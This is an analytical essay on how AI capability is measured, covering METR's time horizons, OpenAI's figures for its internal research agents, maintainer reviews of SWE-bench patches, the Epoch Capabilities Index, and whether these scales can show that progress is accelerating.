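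Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty. METR's own alternatives would mostly lengthen these horizons. Because statisticians disagree even about the direction of the error, an 80% horizon is much less reliable than a 50% one.

### Is half the time enough?

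After METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, commentators worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had already criticised METR's design with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, responded in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argued that this was true only at a success rate of 50%, which he considers a low and arbitrary bar, and that at 80% or 95% the same tasks would still be hard enough to measure progress. He sees unreliability as the main weakness of these systems, and a 50% horizon does not address it.

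METR agrees that a horizon of several hours doesn't mean one can delegate tasks of that length to a system. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. But METR can't measure the 99% horizons Marcus wants, because by its estimate that would require about 300 very different tasks at each length.

People fail at long tasks too, so requiring models to succeed 95% of the time might be unfair. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead looks for the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. At the faster rate, models would reach human level in about 2026 or 2027.

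The idea is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the human success rate. If METR is right that many people failed for irrelevant reasons, the human curve is too low and the models look better than they should. The point where the human and model curves cross is also unstable, because a small change in either curve moves it a long way when their slopes are similar.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

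All these corrections assume that the time a task takes people indicates how hard it is, which isn't always true. Shovelling gravel can take a week without being difficult, and a proof may take only an afternoon because the mathematician already knew the right trick. Human time includes both finding an approach and the routine work of carrying it out, and an AI model may be far better than people at one and far worse at the other. A model that doubles its horizon by getting through more routine work isn't necessarily better at coming up with new ideas.

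METR's case for the measure is mainly empirical. In its suite, the time humans need for a task is closely linked to whether agents succeed at it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that this is because agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with single steps. Even without a theory to explain it, the link can be useful for prediction if it holds for the tasks in question.

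The link between human time and model success holds for METR's suite as a whole, but it can fail elsewhere, even in programming. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. METR says it still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

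Where the method does apply, horizons differ widely between fields, according to METR's note. Horizons for mathematics and software are similar, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Reports of a horizon therefore need to specify the field.

### Which claims survive

None of the objections above refutes the claim that horizons on METR's tasks have grown roughly exponentially. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR's corrected horizons rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours, or 7.5 doublings in 35 months. METR's lowest noise-adjusted estimate for Opus 4.6, which uses only private tasks, is 5 hours 9 minutes. Using that figure still gives 6.3 doublings and lengthens the doubling time only from 4.7 months to 5.6. GPT-4's horizon is also uncertain,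 because it lies in the flat part of the difficulty curve, but raising it to 8 minutes would remove only one more doubling.

The claim that growth has recently become much faster is less secure, because it rests on the models that METR measures least reliably. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous months was real or a statistical artefact. An error of 40% in one model's horizon barely changes a three-year trend, but it can create or hide a jump between two successive models.

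METR's author also sees little sense in asking whether a new model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the forecast it implied, a horizon of one working month by 2030. The data support that doubling time for self-contained software and research tasks. The forecast also depends on difficulty continuing to rise with the time tasks take humans, as it has so far, well beyond the 30-hour limit of METR's older suite.

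## From checkable tasks to work inside AI companies

METR's trend describes tasks that a program can mark, but most jobs include a lot of work that no program could mark. In a benchmark task, an agent might have to repair a function. Everything it needs is in one folder, and the job is done when the tests in that folder pass. In an office, the same fault might arrive as a message that customers think the calendar looks wrong. Someone has to find out what the customers mean, trace the fault to a file that belongs to another team, agree on a change with that team, and decide whether the result is good enough to release.

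Lee, in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes most benchmark tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. METR acknowledges that its own tasks are similar, in a list that Witkin quotes. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for value judgements. No task involves working with or against other agents, and few require care with a limited resource or penalise mistakes. Even within this suite, METR found in 2025 that models did much worse on the less structured, "messier" tasks.

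So benchmark results probably overstate what agents can do at work, but the list can't show by how much.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

METR (2026) examined whether open-source maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes a benchmark's automatic tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real open-source projects, where maintainers decide which changes to accept. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected by real developers*, four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

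Maintainers also reject some human-written changes, and two maintainers may disagree about the same change. According to a summary on daily.dev, METR corrected for this by having maintainers review human-written changes too. In a hypothetical example, if maintainers accept 80% of the human changes and 40% of the agents' changes that pass the tests, the agents' corrected rate is 40/80 = 50%. The finding of roughly one half already includes this correction.

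Some rejections were for poor code quality or damage to other parts of the project. But in many cases the agent had failed to fix the underlying problem, and the tests were too lenient to catch this. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark also found tests that reject correct solutions, so a SWE-bench Verified score can be too high or too low.

METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what the agents can do. The agents had no chance to read comments on a rejected change and try again, as a human programmer would. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR concludes that someone who takes the scores at face value may overestimate how useful agents are without human feedback or a better set-up.

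### How OpenAI measures its own agents

OpenAI has counted how often agents succeed at the work its staff give them. It published a first set of figures on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* and a second in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) dates the second set to 18 November.

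In the September report, the tasks are requests that members of the research organisation made to coding agents as part of their work. OpenAI calls all these people researchers, though some build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI system, called an "agentic classifier", judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI then groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It counts only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and its chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

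This sample covers the work researchers delegate, not AI research as a whole. High-level planning, for instance, makes up very little of what the agents write. The human times are also only estimates. Each of OpenAI's groups spans a factor of two, and even METR's estimates are off by more than a factor of four about a fifth of the time.

The September success rates include tasks on which a researcher stepped in to steer the agent. Over the preceding six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two series don't measure the same thing.

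| Estimated human time | Success without help, March | Success without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and, on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broader categories than the other rows.

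| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| monitoring training runs | 79% |
| answering technical questions | 72% |
| communication | 69% |
| analysis | 58% |
| building research infrastructure | 43% |
| launching training runs | 35% |
| building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

("Inference and serving" code runs finished models for their users.)

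People spend much of their time waiting when they monitor something, so a four-hour monitoring task is hardly more difficult than a one-hour one. Writing code to serve a model takes time because each part has to work with the rest. An agent could therefore complete long monitoring tasks but only short coding tasks, and its average time horizon would depend on how much of each kind of work it received.

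It is harder to tell how well the classifier's verdicts match an expert's. TechRadar reports that work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Infobae adds that some researchers complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that they have to check closely before building on it. The maintainers' reviews also give reason for caution, since the maintainers weren't satisfied with about half of the code that had passed an automatic check.

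### Naam's nine and sixteen minutes

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, turns such figures into time horizons and argues that they contradict the benchmark charts. He derives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data and about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind released with Gemini 4 Argon. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

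Naam compares these values with the time horizons METR's benchmark would suggest for current models. METR has no reliable measurement of these models on its older suite, so he uses a rule of thumb linking the Epoch Capabilities Index to the time horizon. Among the models METR has tested, about five more points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The resulting estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure.

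Naam blames the gap on a selection effect. Benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, so they end up with clear-cut ones. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. He credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do less well on tasks from employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about what the difference means.

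### A rough check

The two rows of OpenAI's figures are enough for a crude version of Naam's calculation. It uses METR's logistic curve and treats each group of tasks as if every task had the length in the middle, on a scale of doublings. That is 170 minutes for the group from two to four hours, and one doubling more for the next. For October,

slope = ln(0.46 / 0.54) − ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.16 + 0.62 = 0.46 per doubling

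80% horizon = 170 / 2^((1.39 + 0.16) / 0.46) ≈ 16 minutes

The same steps give the other values.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he had more data and adjusted his figure upwards. Still, it suggests his estimate is about right for an 80% horizon on these tasks.

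The horizon at 80% success barely moved in seven months, as Naam says, but the horizon at 50% doubled about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months on METR's newest suite, but not drastically so. The two growth rates differ because the odds of success rose faster on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve. Whether OpenAI's data show near-stagnation or rapid growth therefore depends on the success rate chosen. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

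### Where the factor of thirty could come from

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that no agent could satisfy. Researchers sometimes ask for something ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes the agent's tools break. Suppose this spoils 10% of requests at every length. To reach 80% overall, an agent must then succeed at 89% of the remaining tasks, which raises the required odds from 4 to 8. With the slope above, that costs

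ln 2 / 0.46 = 1.5 doublings

and makes the horizon nearly three times shorter. The 50% horizon would shrink by a factor of only 1.4. If 20% of requests were hopeless, only a perfect agent could reach 80%, and no length of task would be short enough for a real one. METR's tasks contain much less of this. Naam's 16 minutes already includes an allowance for unclear or unsolvable requests and for tool errors, and he says that his overall conclusions hardly depend on its size. But the right allowance is a guess, and the result changes quickly with it.

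A larger part of the gap may come from whose time is used to define a task's length. METR times skilled outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on a handful of METR's own software tasks. If OpenAI's estimates are based on a researcher who already knows the code, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could take between 80 minutes and almost five hours by METR's measure, and Naam's factor of 33 would fall to between about 2 and 7. Naam puts this effect at up to tenfold and points out that the gaps are much larger, but it would still account for most of them. It isn't clear, however, what sort of person OpenAI's estimates are based on.

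Some of the gap also comes from extrapolation. According to Naam, the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The rest of the factor of 33 depends on the rule about index points still holding for newer models.

It is harder to tell which way delegation skews the results. Researchers have little reason to hand over work that they expect an agent to botch, so success on all research tasks would probably be lower than on the delegated ones, which strengthens Naam's case. But a researcher may not bother to explain a five-minute job that she can do herself, in which case a disproportionate share of the short tasks that reach the agent would be awkward ones.

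OpenAI also warns that part of the rise in success rates since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. If agents received only monitoring (79% success) and serving code (25%), increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of tasks would raise overall success from 30% to 47% without any improvement in either. OpenAI's September report shows a shift of this kind between January and August, with notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work at which agents do best. It also reports more delegation of longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower success rates. The published figures are not enough to separate these effects from a real gain in ability.

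Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of nine hours is not equivalent to nine hours of a researcher's work. The factor of 33 is much less certain, because it combines a difference in what agents can do with a difference in whose hours are counted.

An agent with a short autonomous horizon can still be useful. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. A researcher can look at a failed attempt, correct the agent and let it continue, but measures of unassisted success don't count what the agent achieves with that help.

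### Tasks without an answer key

Agents least often receive the work that is hardest to score, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. The tests that Kinniment and colleagues published alongside Time Horizon 2 include some tasks of this kind, and Newsroom America describes two of them.

In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the designs. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But according to the same account, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is lower than practical usefulness, for example if it is a competent first draft that still needs a lot of work. In that case, counting only the useful designs misses an improvement that shows up in the ratings.

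The other task asks models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than humans. Nobody can look up the right score for an argument, so the result depends on whose judgement the test treats as correct, and a model could lose points for a defensible difference of opinion. The evaluation design task has a similar weakness, because its judges all work for one organisation and may share its taste. But they would also have to use the evaluations, so they are better placed than most to judge whether one is useful.

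One plausible reason models lag on such tasks is that the results are hard to check automatically. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can check each answer and reward the model immediately. Developers can't easily do this for the choice of a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. The tasks that are easiest to train on are therefore also the easiest to put in a benchmark.

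OpenAI's interviews with its own researchers are consistent with this. Those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. These are recollections from employees of the company that sells the models, and it is often hard to tell who had an idea first. One researcher said he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

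Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, and their grades don't form a scale from which a doubling time could be calculated. A move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" shows that models are improving, but it doesn't give a rate to compare with the growth of the time horizon.

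## Whether the measures agree and what they predict

METR's reviewers can tell that newer models design better evaluations than older ones, but not how much better. Most other measures give numbers, which seem to also show how much better one model is than another. The table compares these measures.

| Measure | What varies | What stays fixed | Unit | Ceiling | Main way the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
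| New picture sets (ImageNetV2) | the pictures | the classes | % correct | 100% | the new pictures may simply be harder |
| Generated game levels (CoinRun) | the layout | the controls and the reward | % of levels solved | 100% | the generator may never vary the feature that matters |
| Rewritten problems (MATH-Perturb) | numbers, wording or method | the subject | points lost | the original score | the new version may be harder |
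| ARC-AGI-3 | the rules of the game | the grid and the keys | squared ratio of human to model actions | 115% per level | the result depends on the harness and on practice with similar games |
| Lengthened puzzles | the number of steps | the rules | steps | the output limit | a long puzzle may be easy |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | the benchmarks | the shape of the curve | points | none | one number hides uneven abilities |
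| METR's time horizon | human working time | automatic marking | minutes or hours | about 16 hours on the older suite | ordinary work is less clear-cut |

A score of 60% on CoinRun cannot be compared with a score of 60% on ARC-AGI-3, so the measures can agree only in a looser sense, for example by ranking models in the same order or showing progress speeding up at the same time.

### Order and distance

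Finishing positions in a race form an *ordinal scale*, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Finishing times form an *interval scale*, on which equal differences mean equal amounts. Judging whether AI progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, because it involves comparing the size of gains at different levels.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 points on its index should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI capability has this property.

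He points out that a score has to be translated twice, first into the ability that the test measures and then into what people care about. If I get 6 out of 10 in a maths test and you get 4, I am probably better at maths, even if both translations are rough. But concluding that I am 50% better would require both translations to be almost exact.

The distances between models on the Epoch index depend on the assumed logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit only because Epoch chose that curve. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and give different distances. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem by itself and is more concerned that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. By his calculation, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. The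 statistical model can separate the effect of steeper benchmarks from that of faster progress only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

Time horizons are easy to understand because they are measured in hours, but Lewis doubts that an hour is a unit of ability. He found that a model's horizon closely follows the share of METR's tasks that it solves, doubling with about every 6 extra percentage points. The same results therefore look like a straight line when plotted as the share solved and like an exponential when plotted in hours. He suspects that the curve is exponential because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

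Treating hours as a measure of ability also implies, oddly, that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all of AI's progress up to Opus 4.5. The corrected horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, a gain of 426 minutes.

I think this is convincing as an objection to reading "twice the horizon" as "twice as capable".

It matters less for forecasts of the horizon itself, because a straight line on a logarithmic chart can predict the next point whatever the units mean. Lewis also accepts that people can often tell a large gap from a small one without an exact scale.

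### What "twice as fast" means

The question of units matters in practice. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to the report, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 for this judgement.

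Suppose the index rose by 15 points in one year and by 28.5 in the next, which is 1.9 times as much. The two gains cover different parts of the scale, so the real speed-up depends on how much a point is worth in each part:

| Value of a point in the higher part | Real speed-up |
|---|---|
| half as much as in the lower part | 0.95 times (none) |
| the same | 1.9 times |
| twice as much | 3.8 times |

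The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include this uncertainty, because it takes the index as given. Measuring progress in hours would change the result again. If five points double the time horizon, a horizon that starts at one hour reaches 8 hours after the first year and 416 after the second. The gains are 7 and 408 hours, so progress is 58 times as fast in the second year. Even a steady 15 points a year would look like an eightfold speed-up when measured in hours.

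The choice of starting date matters too, especially when few models have come out since. In estimates that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a break at Opus 4.5 gave a speed-up of 1.86 times, while a break at Opus 4.6, less than three months later, gave 4.28 times. METR had more models in October. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* (2026), reports that METR varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the models, and that nearly every version still gave a speed-up of around two times. She also reports Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that allowing for this lowers the speed-up to about 1.4 times.

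Some evidence suggests that the points are unequal. According to Rodriguez, METR notes that growth in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI systems are now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The scores may therefore understate recent progress in mathematics. But Infobae reports that METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

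Comparing when two companies reach the same score on the same index avoids the problem of units. If they reach it eight months apart, the gap is eight months, however much a point is worth. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

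METR also used evidence other than the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether that evidence depends less on the choice of scale.

Anthropic has also tied safety measures to this ratio. It plans stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic put the speed-up below two. METR's estimate from the company's private figures was 1.97, which differs from 2 by far less than the uncertainty in the measurement. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has passed the threshold.

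Economic measures can also mislead, though Lewis thinks they are the least bad alternative because people care about money directly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate rises too, even if neither company is growing faster.

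### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scores

The choice of scoring scale can also make steady progress look sudden. Researchers had called many abilities of language models "emergent" because small models lacked them and larger models seemed to acquire them abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often made these gains look abrupt.

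If a model doing addition gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right independently with probability p, its success rate under all-or-nothing scoring is p¹⁰. The same compounding formula applies to long tasks.

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they measured how far an answer was from the correct one, instead of only whether it matched, the sudden gains became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

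The argument doesn't settle which score matters. A bank needs every digit of a sum to be correct, so for a bank the jump is real. The argument also doesn't explain why accuracy on single digits improves when it does, and it doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports that on some tasks, even with graded scoring, models stayed at chance level until their general error in predicting text fell below a threshold.

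Lewis's objection also applies here, because "gradual" and "sudden" both describe distances on a scale. The experiments show that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of a jump in ability, but they can't show that ability grows smoothly.

### Do breadth and length rise together?

The Epoch index and METR's time horizon are the two measures most often used to chart AI progress. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. Naam applies the same rule to the 80% horizon. If the index rises by 15 points a year,

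15 / 5 = 3 doublings a year, or one every 4 months

This is close to the 4.2 months that the UK AI Security Institute calculated from METR's data. *METR Time Horizons* puts the horizon's growth at about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings, which would correspond to a rise of 17 points a year on the index. The index has actually risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The rule is less exact for individual models. These figures use the index scores from late summer 2026 and METR's corrected 50% horizons:

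| Models | Gain on the index | Growth of the horizon | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 16.5 | 10 times | 5.0 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 7.3 | 4.5 times | 3.4 |

The margins of error on the index are wide enough that both rows could reflect the same underlying rate, but the difference matters for forecasts. GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points higher than GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 3 hours. At 5 points per doubling, Astra's horizon would be about 32 hours, and at 3.4 it would be about 96.

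Epoch AI found that the index accelerated six months before the time horizon did, and by more than twice as much. If the conversion between the two measures were exact, they would have accelerated together.

The two measures would probably agree to some extent even if breadth and length had little to do with each other, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years are strongly correlated. Both measures also cover many of the same models, favour tasks that a program can mark, and include a lot of programming, which developers have worked hard to improve. A more demanding test would be whether, among models released at about the same time, those with higher index scores also have longer horizons.

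Lewis suggests that even the acceleration in 2024 could come from a shared flaw. Around that time, the leading models had mastered METR's shortest tasks and moved on to longer ones, which he thinks separate models more sharply. The index was also gaining many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Both changes would make steady progress look faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures, and only WeirdML, a single benchmark that doesn't change in this way, showed no acceleration. Lewis admits that this is far from conclusive. WeirdML also separates models less sharply than most benchmarks, so it might miss a real change.

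### Predicting results on a new task

A measure of generalisation is most useful if it predicts how well a model will do on an untested task. One reason to expect such predictions to work is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single common factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, much as psychologists find in people's test scores. The Epoch index uses the same pattern to predict missing benchmark scores.

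However, a common factor describes a particular group of test-takers. Lewis expects the factor would be much weaker if people took the models' benchmarks or models took human intelligence tests. The factor also gives little information about performance on tasks unlike those in the collection, such as requests from OpenAI's own staff, on which agents seem to do much worse than the index implies.

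In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for what a question can require, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and keeping track of what one knows. Each scale describes levels from 0 to 5 or above. A language model used these descriptions to rate more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

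The researchers compared these ratings with the results of 15 models. For each model and each scale, they estimated the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, which gives each model a profile of 18 abilities. A model that reaches level 3 in reasoning and level 5 in scientific knowledge will probably fail a question that needs level 4 reasoning and hardly any science, but answer one that needs level 4 science and hardly any reasoning, a difference that can't be predicted from a single average score.

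A predictor trained on the ratings did better than predictors that used only the text of the questions, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on. The ratings also show what a benchmark actually tests. One collection of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also required a lot of knowledge.

This is the best evidence here that a measure can predict success on tasks other than those it was built on. But all the benchmarks used fairly short questions, so the results don't show that 18 ratings could predict whether an agent will finish a week-long project. The ratings also depend on the language model that assigns them and the scales the researchers chose.

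### Difficulty without people or particular models

Most of these methods define difficulty by how people or existing models do. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023), tried to avoid both. They start from the fact that training examples alone never determine the right answer for new cases. Many possible rules fit the examples, and a network picks a good one only because of its *inductive biases*, the preferences built into its design and training procedure. The harder a task is to generalise on, the more information these biases have to supply:

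difficulty = −log₂ (share of the rules fitting the training data that also work on new cases)

If 1,024 rules fit the examples and only one of them works on new cases, the difficulty is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If more examples eliminate all but 64 of the rules, the difficulty falls to 6 bits.

Nobody can list all the possible rules for a real task, so Boopathy and colleagues calculate an approximate bound on difficulty. It depends mainly on the data's *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways the inputs vary. Difficulty grows exponentially with this dimension, and extra training examples reduce difficulty much more slowly. By this measure, noisy observations made a simple balancing task far harder to generalise on. Tasks that require learning how to learn were far harder than ordinary classification, because the system must generalise over a much larger space of possibilities.

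The measure can be calculated without human completion times or model scores, but researchers must choose which rules count as possible. Boopathy and colleagues use combinations of wave-like functions up to a maximum frequency, and a different choice would change the number of bits. It is also unclear how to apply the measure to a task such as debugging a program, where nobody knows the intrinsic dimension. Because the measure describes a task independently of any model, it can't predict on its own which models will succeed.
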